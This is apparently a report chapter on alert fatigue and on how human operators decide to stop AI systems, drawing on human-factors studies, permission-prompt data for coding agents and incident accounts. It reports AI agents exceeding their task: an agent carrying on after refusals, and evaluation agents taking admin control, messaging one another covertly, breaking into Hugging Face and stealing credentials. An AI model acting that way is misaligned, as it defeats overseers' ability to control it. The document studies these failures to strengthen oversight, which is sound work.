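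Joachim Meyer, who studies how people use automated warnings, distinguished two ways an operator can depend on a monitor. Compliance is the tendency to act when an alert comes, and reliance is the tendency to do nothing when no alert comes. A false alert gives the operator a reason to comply less. When a monitor misses an event, she has a reason to rely on it less and check the activity herself. If people kept these responses separate, false alerts would affect only compliance and missed events would affect only reliance.

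Experiments suggest that false alerts do wider damage than missed failures. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), students tracked a moving target while an imperfect automated aid helped them watch a simulated system for failures. An aid prone to false alarms hurt their overall performance more than one prone to misses. It reduced both compliance and reliance, while the aid prone to misses appeared to reduce only reliance.

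Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler found a similar asymmetry in a later experiment, reported in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*. People's trust in the aid's silence depended on how many of its alerts were real, but how readily they acted on an alert did not depend on whether they could trust its silence. The asymmetry appeared in their decisions and response times, but not in their ratings of their own confidence. One plausible reason is that a false alert interrupts people and can make the whole aid look badly built, while a missed event may go unnoticed.

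Ignoring alerts can improve a person's other work. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) describes student pilots performing a tracking task similar to flying while a display warned of nearby traffic. As the warnings became more prone to false alerts, the pilots complied less and tracked better. A company that judges its operators by their routine output could therefore see that output improve as they stop reading alerts.

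The reason for the asymmetry is still uncertain. In *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation whose response bias matches their own*, Bartlett and McCarley (2018) tested whether cautious people prefer an aid that raises many alerts and less cautious people prefer one that raises few. They found no such preference in a simulated baggage-screening task where the scoring rewarded either more or less caution.

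This doesn't mean that an AI company should accept more missed emergencies to reduce false alerts. The experiments measured how each kind of error changed people's performance in a laboratory task, where nobody lost data or money because of a miss. Participants also saw enough misses to learn from them. The invented AI service's monitor misses one emergency in ten years, so an operator will see plenty of false alerts but almost never a miss that would teach her to rely on the monitor less. Her habits will reflect only the false alerts, so the company has to tell her that the monitor can also miss emergencies.

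### Answering only a share of alerts

People often respond to uncertain events in proportion to how likely the events are, which psychologists call probability matching. If a light is green 70 per cent of the time, many people will guess green about 70 per cent of the time, although always guessing green would be right more often. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, tested whether people do the same with alarms by comparing each person's response rate with the share of alarms that were real. About 90 per cent of people matched their response rate to that share. The other 10 per cent answered all the alarms or none.

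When the alerts look alike, matching is a poor policy. The threshold formula for stopping a system also applies to answering an alert, with *F* now the cost of answering a false one. If the operator answers a share *r* of the alerts, the expected cost per alert is

*r*(1 − *p*)*F* + (1 − *r*)*pM*.

This is a straight line in *r*, so its lowest point is at one end. She should answer every alert if *p* is above the threshold, and none if it is below. Setting *r* equal to *p* performs somewhere between the best policy and the worst.

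If the operator who received 200 alerts in a year, 10 of them real, had answered 10 at random, she would have caught an average of 0.5 real emergencies. If she had chosen her 10 from the 14 alerts with strong evidence, she would have expected to catch about four. Answering only some alerts can therefore be sensible when the evidence differs between them, provided she answers those with the strongest evidence. When two alerts have equally strong evidence, ignoring one makes sense only if she lacks the time for both.

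Probability matching is a strong habit, but people can recognise that it is a mistake. *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* found that people matched even when money was at stake and there was no pattern to exploit. When the experimenters described the better strategy of always choosing the more likely outcome, many matchers rated it as superior. Matchers also scored lower on a test of whether people stop to question an intuitive answer. The researchers concluded that matching is an intuitive response that people can override by deliberating, but often do not.

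A written rule can settle in advance which alerts an operator must open. It might require her to open every alert that reports a transfer to an unknown server, but allow her to leave failed logins until the morning. She then doesn't have to decide alert by alert, perhaps while half asleep. The rule works only if she has time to follow it; if it required her to open all 100 alerts a day, she would go back to choosing which ones to open.

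The experiment on alarms was far shorter than a job, and its result may not hold when the share of true alarms is very small. If the operator of the invented AI service matched that share exactly, they would answer about one of its 36,500 alerts a year. Real operators would probably answer more at first, because the company pays them to, and then settle into a habit that the experiment cannot predict.

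### Attention during a long watch

People watching a screen for an occasional signal detect fewer signals as the watch goes on. Norman Mackworth showed this in the 1940s, in work prompted by the problems of radar operators. For two hours, participants watched a pointer move round a dial in small steps and reported the few times it took a double step. Their detection rate fell within the first half hour. They failed to report double steps even though they had not decided that these were unimportant.

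Hospital nurses show a related decline over a shift, though in response time rather than detection. In the 2017 study by Bonafide and colleagues, response times were 15 per cent longer with each hour of the shift, rising from about 6 minutes in the second hour to 14 in the eighth. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) lists physical and mental fatigue among the factors. The nurses spent most of that time walking between patients, so their fatigue may have had little to do with watching for signals. Responses may also slow because work accumulates towards the end of a shift.

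The usual remedies for declining attention are shorter watches, breaks and changes of task. Automated monitoring also helps, because staff no longer have to watch continuously. The decline is therefore mainly a problem for staff who keep a live dashboard in view, such as a team supervising a risky evaluation overnight. It should matter less for an operator woken at home by an alert, although someone woken in the middle of the night is also less alert than usual.

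The signals in most watch-keeping experiments also disappear, so a person who misses one cannot go back to it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts this with cancer screening, where the image stays on the screen and the radiologist can look at it for as long as the schedule allows. An AI agent's log is like the image. A line that an operator overlooks is still there, so we need to explain why she stopped reading.

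### Missing what is rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, a pattern known as the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) demonstrated it with an artificial version of airport baggage screening, in which people searched cluttered images for a target. People missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one and 30 per cent when 1 in 100 did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The experiment changed how often targets appeared, so the extra misses did not come from harder targets.

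People miss rare targets partly because they stop searching too early. After looking through 99 harmless images, a searcher has learned that "nothing there" is almost always the right answer and gives it sooner. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* describes this as a low quitting threshold, in which people inspect less of the display and often respond before they have looked at the target. They also need more evidence before reporting a possible target they have seen, because when targets are rare, it is more likely to be something else.

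Experts show the effect in their own work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of an urban hospital's screening service. They spread the cases over nine months so that cancer stayed about as rare as before. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half of the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers in ordinary work and 12 per cent of the same cancers in the session.

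Researchers have had trouble finding a remedy for missed rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, which included making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only attempt that increased detection of rare targets was giving people short bursts of searches in which targets were common and they learned whether they had been right. It also increased false alarms. In the eye-movement paper, feedback on where people had looked did not improve their searches.

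One possible remedy is to add known targets to real work, as airport systems can insert the image of a weapon into the scan of a harmless bag. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that such insertions did no better at detecting cancers than having two people read each mammogram. A more recent paper, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (January 2026), presents inserted test searches as a way to reduce the effect, but also calls the effect stubborn. The method is worth trying, but an occasional drill may not solve the problem.

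When operators shut down AI systems, the rarity of real problems should matter most during diagnosis. The operator opens a log of several thousand lines, one of which may show a password being sent outside the company. If her last hundred logs were harmless, she may close this one after a few screens. Requiring her to keep the log open for ten minutes would probably achieve little, because slowing people down did not help in the laboratory. It would be better for the software to extract the relevant lines, such as every outside address the agent contacted, and require a decision on each. These studies did not test that remedy, and it would fail if the software left out a relevant line.

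Short bursts of staged emergencies could also help, but the laboratory result suggests that they would lead operators to mistake harmless logs for emergencies. A company may accept those mistakes if they cause pauses, but not if they cause full shutdowns.

### Too many alerts at once

Overload begins when alerts arrive faster than a person can assess them. The person then skims, dismisses alerts in batches or works on one problem while another gets worse. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) compares overload with desensitisation, a decline in response to the same alert after repeated exposure, as explanations for alert fatigue. The remedy for overload is fewer alerts, but desensitisation could require a redesign that makes a familiar alert noticeable again.

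One study covered 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York over three and a half years. Their software showed them 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. More than a quarter of a typical clinician's reminders repeated one that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year.

Clinicians were 30 per cent less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit, and 10 per cent less likely for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. Acceptance did not vary with the number of patients or visits a clinician had. When a reminder was repeated, clinicians who had rejected it the first time rejected 87.9 per cent of the later ones, compared with 51.9 per cent for those who had first accepted it. The researchers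 did not check which rejections were correct, but many probably were, since a patient who has refused a flu vaccine in October may refuse it again in November.

Ancker and colleagues could examine only six newly introduced reminders for desensitisation. Only one showed an early peak and then a fall. It was a flu vaccine reminder, which had probably become unnecessary because patients had been vaccinated elsewhere. They also cite a trial with the opposite result, in which doctors' response rate to alerts about patients who might join a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 per cent over 36 weeks. Interest may have faded because joining a study is optional in a way that treatment is not.

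The analysis compared clinicians with one another, so it does not prove that an extra reminder would cut a given clinician's response by 30 per cent. Clinicians with more reminders may have had patients with more complicated needs. Even so, the result is a further reason to merge repeated alerts. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review from July 2026, lists other remedies, including ranked alerts, required reasons for rejecting serious ones, and software that learns which alerts to suppress. Only single-site studies have shown that each of these is feasible.

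The explosion at the Milford Haven refinery shows how overload can affect a decision to stop. On the morning of 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire and upset several processing units. The operators kept one unit running while they tried to stabilise it. The control system showed a control valve as open when it was shut, so liquid built up with no way out. About five hours after the storm, some 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people.

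HSE's investigation report found that two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every two or three seconds. That is about 25 times the rate that later guidance allows during an upset, and about eight times the rate at which a backlog formed in the simulator tests with pipeline operators. An operator who spent two seconds on each alarm would have had almost no time left to work out that liquid was entering a vessel and not leaving it.

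HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists among the failings an excessive number of alarms, screens that gave no overview of the process, and "attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down." The operators knew that they had a serious problem, so they were not dismissing the alarms as false. But deciding to shut down required a view of the whole unit, which alarms arriving one by one did not give them.

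Fewer alarms would not have corrected the false reading from the valve, and poor maintenance and an earlier modification to the plant also contributed to the accident. This is only one case, and investigators who know the outcome can pick out the crucial alarm more easily than the people in the control room could. But someone overseeing AI agents could face a similar choice if hundreds of them triggered alerts together. Grouping the alerts on a screen that also showed whether the situation was getting worse would be more useful than a faster way to acknowledge each one.

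### Staff who receive a few pages a week

Some operators of AI systems will see very few alerts. A small on-call team might receive three pages (urgent messages to a phone or pager) a week because software or other staff have dealt with the rest. None of the studies above tested people in that position, so applying the findings to them requires a judgement about what drives each mechanism.

Operators who receive few alerts will probably still lose trust in them if many are false, because trust depends on how many alerts are real. Even three false pages a week add up to 156 a year. Infrequent alerts can also be unreliable. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examined an air traffic system in West Africa that raised 315 conflict alerts in 11 months, about one a day. Experts classed 313 of them as false.

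Trust may also recover slowly. If a better monitor raised the share of real pages from almost none to 1 in 100, an operator who received three pages a week would wait about eight months on average for the first real one. Until then, she would have only the company's assurance that the monitor had improved.

There is some evidence that even a few messages can wear people down. Ancker and colleagues cite a randomised trial of public health messages sent by email, fax or text, in which each additional message a week reduced the odds that a recipient remembered a message's content by 41 per cent. If half of the recipients would otherwise have remembered it, one more message a week would lower that share to about 37 per cent. The figure probably does not apply to urgent pages, because answering a page is very different from remembering a health bulletin, but the trial does show that the effect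 can occur with far fewer than hundreds of alerts a day.

Probability matching is less certain at this volume, because an operator who sees three pages a week has little experience from which to learn what share are real. She may take her estimate from colleagues who tell her on her first day that the pages are always false alarms. The remedy takes much less time here. Three pages at ten minutes each take half an hour a week, so the company can require her to investigate all of them and record what she finds.

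The low-prevalence effect should partly apply to operators who receive few pages. Emergencies are still rare, and an operator whose every investigation has found nothing has a reason to end the next one early. But the laboratory searchers viewed images in quick succession, and radiologists read large numbers of mammograms. An operator who investigates three pages a week has more time for each and is less likely to fall into a routine. She also gets less practice, and might fail to recognise a real theft because she has never seen one.

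The decline in vigilance over a long watch should hardly affect these operators, since they don't have to watch anything between pages. Overload depends directly on volume, but a weekly average can hide it. An average of three pages a week could mean 39 in one night and none for the rest of the quarter. If one fault spreads to many agents, an operator used to quiet weeks will have had no practice handling so many pages at once, so the company should plan staffing and the operator's screen for the worst ten minutes rather than the average week.

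## How people respond to alerts and approval requests from AI systems

The best data on how people supervise AI systems come from software developers. Coding agents send them approval requests, also called permission prompts, each asking to take one action, such as deleting a file. A developer may answer dozens or hundreds of these a day. Researchers know much less about operators who receive alerts and can stop a whole system, although OpenAI has published a detailed account of one such case from the summer of 2026.

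### Permission prompts in Claude Code

In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default setting of its coding agent, Claude Code, so that the two-stage classifier described earlier now decides on most actions that once needed the user's permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the data behind the change, which show that users had approved 97 per cent of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post put the figure at 93 per cent.

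A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading. If 1 prompt in 1,000 were for a dangerous action, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of them. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but it suspects that many users approve by reflex, because the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposes. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because a user can reject a plan for being clumsy or missing the point, while a single command within an agreed plan offers less to disagree with.

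Many users have changed their settings to get fewer prompts. By June 2026, about 48 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule broad enough to let the agent run practically any command without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Some of these users may have trusted the agent or confined it to a machine where it could do little harm, so the figures do not measure fatigue alone.

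Anthropic then tested whether people notice a dangerous request. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its classifier.

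The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent), and the classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent). Anthropic also reports how often each blocked a command that the other let through, so readers can calculate how many commands both blocked and how many both let through.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
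| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

As a second check on the classifier, the testers would have caught only six of the 116 commands it wrongly allowed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's. Both probably missed some commands because those commands looked harmless. However, the testers did not know they were looking for danger. A reviewer who received only suspicious commands, with a reason for each, might do better.

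Testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. In the later stage, testers blocked clearly dangerous commands not much more often than ordinary users refuse commands of any kind (3 per cent).

This decline looks like fatigue, but it could also reflect differences between testers, because each tester saw only one planted command. People who click through prompts quickly are more likely to reach the fiftieth, so the later group may have contained more careless testers from the start. Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose when to show the planted command or how many testers saw it late. Testing the same people early and late would give better evidence.

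Even if fatigue caused the whole decline, it would explain only a small part of the failure. About five in six testers approved the dangerous command early in the session, before repeated prompts could have tired them. They may have brought a habit of approving prompts from their ordinary work, or may never have expected a prompt to matter.

The artificial setting could have affected the result in either direction. Testers who knew they were being evaluated may have been more careful than usual. They may also have been less careful, because they were not working on their own code and had less reason to fear a destructive command in a test environment. Anthropic was also testing its own product. It gives no figure for how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in this experiment, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053. The 0.4 per cent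 of wrong blocks reported earlier came from different commands and an earlier version of the classifier.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and used a model to grade the harm in each. Of the sessions in which users approved actions themselves, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of sessions that used the classifier. Unlike the participants in the experiment, these users were doing their own work. However, they had chosen how to run the agent, so those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier jobs.

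Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, but its experiment suggests this review will achieve little if the important request arrives after 50 trivial ones and looks just like them.

### Approving an action and ordering a shutdown

An agent that asks permission does not act until the user answers, so a tired user allows a dangerous action only by clicking "yes". An alert usually arrives while the activity is already under way, so a tired operator can let it continue by doing nothing. A company could make alerts safer by having the system pause whenever one goes unanswered. This would help when the operator is asleep, but the Claude Code data suggest that it would not help when the operator is awake and dismisses alerts by habit.

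Refusing an action is also far less disruptive than stopping a system. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code receives the refusal with an instruction to find a safer way, and usually continues. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, the software ends the process.

Anthropic explains that the design works only if a wrong block causes little disruption. If each action independently had a 0.4 per cent chance of being wrongly blocked, a session of 200 actions would have about a 55 per cent chance of at least one wrong block. If every block ended the session, more than half of such sessions would fail needlessly. The payroll company Gusto, an Anthropic customer, found a block in about 10 per cent of its sessions. If the invented AI service had the same rate and sent an alert for each affected session, its operators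 would receive 10,000 alerts a day.

The classifier can be strict because its mistakes usually lead to just one retry. A false shutdown could cut off thousands of customers, so the classifier's success does not show that a similar program should order full shutdowns. A program with the same error rates might be suitable for pausing a single agent if restarting it is quick and loses no work.

It is harder to predict how people's behaviour would carry over to a manual shutdown. Testers approved most of the dangerous commands even though refusing would have had almost no consequences for them, and an operator who must halt a whole service has more reason to hesitate. But operators rarely face that decision, and people may take rare, large decisions more seriously. The users who rejected 39 per cent of plans were reading at least some of what the agent showed them.

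The two jobs also require different knowledge. A careful reader could have recognised the dangerous command on the tester's screen, but an operator deciding on a shutdown often has to work out from logs what several agents have done and whether anyone authorised it. In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out that the user of an agent has to pursue a goal and supervise the agent at the same time. A developer with a deadline wants the next step to go ahead, while an on-call operator usually has no stake in the agent's task, though she may want to finish quickly and go back to sleep.

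### How developers describe their own attention

Developers' accounts help explain the high approval rate. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skim them, and 20.6 per cent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after the agent kept asking for similar ones.

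Nearly half of the survey respondents believe they read requests carefully, but fewer than one in seven of Anthropic's testers blocked a clearly dangerous one. The two groups may differ, and the survey relied on volunteers recruited through professional contacts and social media. Still, the gap is another reason to prefer unannounced test alerts to surveys.

About 77 per cent of respondents also said they check more carefully when an agent requests permission to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64 per cent said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is sensible, but it works only if the person notices what kind of request has arrived. Someone who approves from habit may not notice that a command deletes something.

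Several interviewees said they relax when the agent works in a controlled environment, and 82 per cent of respondents were more willing to grant permission there. Anthropic's testers worked in such an environment, so some of their approvals may have reflected a reasonable belief that nothing could go wrong. The same belief could mislead staff who supervise evaluations, because they too expect the test environment to contain any damage.

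Interrupting an agent is closer to pausing it than refusing a single request is. In the survey, 69 per cent said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents while they work. These developers are stopping their own agents, usually by pressing one key and without needing anyone's agreement, so the figure is weak evidence of who would halt a service that other people use. Refusing a request may not be enough. One interviewee refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking but carried on working, and the interviewee could not tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusal.

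Rules written in advance do not necessarily solve the problem. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Ting Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Some approved each action, some relied on automated review, and others wrote standing rules about which consequences to allow. The standing rules blocked fewer of the actions that exceeded the agent's task than either alternative. The people who wrote them had mostly chosen "ask", which sent the decisions back to them during the day, and they then explicitly approved most of the excessive actions. A rule that tells an operator to decide when the alert comes only postpones the decision, perhaps to a worse time.

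In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) examined 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents deleting, corrupting or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. Problems with how users reviewed agents' actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had set the agent to run without asking for approval, and in 31 the approval prompt did not give them enough information to judge the action. Some reports fell into both groups.

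When users turn prompts off, it is often because the prompts obstruct their work. One user disabled a protection against deletion so that an agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project. Another prompt was for permission to run a setup script, which looks routine, but the script could contain anything. In such cases, the user needs to see which files the command would change or where it would send data, because even a careful reading of the prompt would not reveal the danger.

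The 290 reports cannot show how often prompts fail, because people seldom post a complaint when a prompt works and the researchers did not count the dangerous actions that users refused. The 80 reports in which prompts were turned off also do not prove that prompts would have prevented the damage, because people approve many dangerous commands when prompts are on.

Zhong and colleagues propose asking people for approval less often while showing them more information. Their experimental file system holds an agent's changes in a temporary area, where the user can review them together before making them permanent. It still asks before the agent reads sensitive files, because nobody can undo a leak. Being able to reverse an agent's changes also makes an operator's slow response less harmful, but the method covers only files on one machine.

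Mitchell and colleagues argue that long experience with agents can weaken the skills people need to supervise them, because people who delegate work lose practice at doing it and know less about its current state. They cite a study by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. That habit would make close reading of plans in Claude Code less effective, since a harmless plan can lead to a harmful command. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating staff, training them to recognise fatigue and deliberately slowing some decisions. They base much of their case on other kinds of automation and do not test whether these measures improve the supervision of agents.

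### Attention as a limited budget

If tired people miss more, sending them more requests could make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explores this with a mathematical model rather than a study of people. In the model, an automatic guard scores how risky each action looks, lets low-scoring actions run and sends the rest to a human reviewer. When a larger share goes to the reviewer, the guard alone decides on fewer dangerous actions, but the reviewer gets more tired.

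The model assumes that a reviewer catches every dangerous action until some number of reviews, *C*, and then gets steadily worse. After *n* reviews, the probability of catching a dangerous action is

max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)).

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 reviews catches everything at first, 60 per cent after 45 reviews, and 20 per cent from the sixty-fifth review onwards. Turan applied this curve to 125 actions of a coding agent to find what share of them the guard should send to the reviewer.

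| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, sending every action to a person is less safe than letting the guard decide some alone. Turan states that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. A different curve could change the share of actions that is safest to send, and if people did not tire, sending all of them would be safest.

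A real company should not base its settings on these numbers. Turan chose the 125 actions to be difficult and was the only person to label them. Two-thirds counted as dangerous, a far higher share than is plausible in ordinary work. The paper used three AI personas to measure how much reviewers disagree. One labelled 87 actions safe and another only 45. This gap may indicate that the cases were contestable, but it does not show how much people would disagree.

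Testers in Anthropic's experiment caught 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, whereas in the model, a fresh reviewer catches all of them. A rough way to adjust for this is to scale the whole curve down to start at 17 per cent. The safest share of actions to send for review stays the same, because the detection rate falls by the same proportion at every point on the curve. But with a capacity of 25, choosing that share over sending everything would prevent only about 2.5 more misses per 100 dangerous actions, rather than the 15 in the table. If people are that poor at catching danger when fresh, giving them better information would help more than carefully limiting how much they review.

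The model also leaves out the reviewer's recovery during rest, so it describes only one continuous stretch of work and cannot be used to decide how long breaks and shifts should be. It predicts no fatigue for a small on-call team that receives three pages a week, although such a team may still lose trust in its alerts.

### OpenAI's alerts in June and July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face, which prompted several of the American shutdown bills, began in ExploitGym, an evaluation OpenAI uses to measure how well a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI later published a technical report that gives the dates of the alerts its staff received and the decisions they made.

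| Date | Alert | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool reports that something is scanning OpenAI's internal research network. | Staff trace the activity to the evaluation. On-call staff advise that they do not need to stop it. |
| 5 July | Monitoring raises an alert after heavy use by agents has made an internal software service unavailable. | Staff find that agents have gained administrator-level control of the service. They take it offline and rebuild it with new restrictions. Evaluations of hacking ability resume on 7 July. |
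| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | A security tool reports unusual activity by internal accounts. | At 17:37 UTC, staff begin stopping the running evaluations. |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, after the restart and before the third alert. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's staff first found evidence on 20 July that its agents might have been the attackers.

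On 27 June, two weeks before the incident, the responders investigated the alert and correctly identified the evaluation behind it, but they misjudged how serious the activity was. OpenAI's report does not support alert fatigue as the explanation. It does not blame fatigue, and it gives no figures for how many alerts staff received or how many were false.

OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff thought the evaluation could continue. One likely reason is that it was a hacking test, so an agent probing a network could look like it was doing its assigned task. The same behaviour would be alarming in a customer-service product. An alert that often goes off during normal runs of a test is weak evidence of an emergency. A more useful monitor would distinguish attacks on the test's intended targets from attacks on anything else.

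Some information also failed to reach the people who needed it. The responders on 27 June had found that agents were using the internal software service to leave messages for one another. An internal team had seen similar messages, along with unauthorised internet access, in late May. Yet OpenAI says that when staff dealt with the 5 July failure, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the messages or understand their significance. Staff repaired the weaknesses they had found in the service, and the evaluations resumed two days later.

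A better-rested operator would not necessarily have corrected this. The leaders needed the June finding when they were dealing with the July failure. That calls for a shared record of earlier alerts and a rule about which findings staff must report to leaders. OpenAI says it is now defining which kinds of behaviour require escalation and clarifying who may decide to pause an activity or approve restarting it. The company also accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

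Fatigue may still have played a part. To find out, an investigator would need to know how many alerts each responder had handled that week, what share were false, and how long the responder spent on each. Thin weekend staffing could also have affected all three responses, since 27 June was a Saturday and 5 and 19 July were Sundays. OpenAI does not say how many people were on duty.

Five hours and 34 minutes passed between the third alert and the first stops, a rare measurement of delay in stopping AI systems. The alert came at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, though the responders may have been elsewhere. OpenAI does not report when someone acknowledged the alert, how long the diagnosis took or whether anyone had to wait for approval, so the delay is not evidence for or against any particular authorisation rule.

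About two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, agents were reading stored passwords and keys, and they obtained 956 of them. Later that afternoon they gained control of more of OpenAI's internal systems. Stopping the agents within two and a half hours of the alert might have prevented much of this.

The full shutdown also took longer than five and a half hours, because that figure covers only the time until staff began to stop the evaluations. Staff did not fully block new runs until 20 July. By 23 July, OpenAI believed that it had shut down all work involving the family of models behind most of the attack, but on 29 July it found and shut down another version. Stopping an evaluation was evidently much quicker than finding every running copy of the models.

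OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced, which examines models' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made this claim with the benefit of hindsight and did not give a false alert rate. A page might not have stopped the evaluation either, since it continued after the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. OpenAI has since told staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

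Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also reviewed the incident. OpenAI says their task was to assess how the models behaved, so this account of what its staff knew and decided comes from the company's own report.

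## How false shutdowns happen and what they cost

A false shutdown is the opposite of the error OpenAI's on-call staff made in June 2026, when they let a dangerous evaluation continue. It can begin with a false alert, a misread log, a drill, an accidental button press, a hoax or a missed deadline. Requiring a second person to authorise the shutdown would prevent some of these mistakes but make little difference to others.

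### False alerts and misread activity

Suppose a monitor has an outdated list of the company's servers. It reports that an agent is sending passwords to an outside address, when the agent is only writing to a new backup server. The alert is detailed and alarming, so the operator believes it and stops the service. To catch the mistake, she needs evidence that does not come from the monitor, such as the network team's record of who owns the address. A colleague who reads the same alert will probably believe it too. At Milford Haven, extra operators would all have seen the same false valve reading.

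Sometimes the monitor describes the activity correctly and the operator misjudges it. For example, a customer may have told an agent to attack the customer's own network as a security test. The log then shows a real attack, and reading more of it will not reveal that the customer gave permission. With a register of approved tests and the phone number of the person responsible for each, the operator could check in a minute. In these cases a second person helps if they know something the operator does not, so the customer's account manager would be more useful than another on-call engineer.

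A register of approved tests can also make staff too relaxed. OpenAI's responders correctly traced the scanning of their internal network to an approved evaluation, then let it continue. Each entry should therefore list the systems the test may touch, so the operator can check whether the agents have gone beyond them.

### The Hawaii missile alert

On the morning of 13 January 2018, people across Hawaii received a warning, reproduced in the Benton Institute's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*: "BALLISTIC MISSILE THREAT INBOUND TO HAWAII. SEEK IMMEDIATE SHELTER. THIS IS NOT A DRILL." There was no missile. An officer at the state's emergency agency had mistaken the agency's own drill for a real attack. This was a public warning rather than a shutdown, but it shows in unusual detail how a test can lead someone to take a drastic real step.

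The agency's administrator told reporters that day that "the wrong button was pushed", according to CBS News' *Hawaii missile alert*. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and telephone networks, investigated and reached a different conclusion. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presents the FCC's preliminary findings, including the following timeline.

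| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:00 | The night supervisor tells the day supervisor about a drill. The day supervisor thinks it is for the night shift, and so is not there to supervise it. |
| 8:05 | The night supervisor phones the day shift's warning officers, pretending to be US Pacific Command, and plays a recorded message. |
| 8:07 | An officer sends a live missile alert to the whole state. |
| 8:08 | The officer's own phone sounds the alert, the first sign in the room that it has reached the public. |
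| 8:09 | The agency's director tells the governor that the alert was false. |
| 8:12 | The agency cancels further transmission. |
| 8:13–8:26 | Staff contact county agencies, radio and television stations. Calls from the public clog the phone lines. |
| 8:20 | The agency posts on Facebook and Twitter that there is no threat. |
| 8:24 | The governor shares the post. He later says he could not do so sooner because he did not know his Twitter password. |
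| 8:27 | Staff meet to discuss how to send a correction. |
| 8:30 | They call the federal emergency agency, FEMA, get through on the second attempt, and agree on the type of message within a minute. |
| 8:31 | An official logs in and starts writing the correction. |
| 8:45 | The correction goes out. |

The recording opened and closed with "exercise, exercise, exercise", as the drill's script required. In between, it departed from the script and used the text of a live alert, including the sentence "this is not a drill". Three officers heard the call on a speakerphone. The one at the alert terminal later wrote that they heard "this is not a drill" but not the word "exercise". The other two said they understood that it was a drill.

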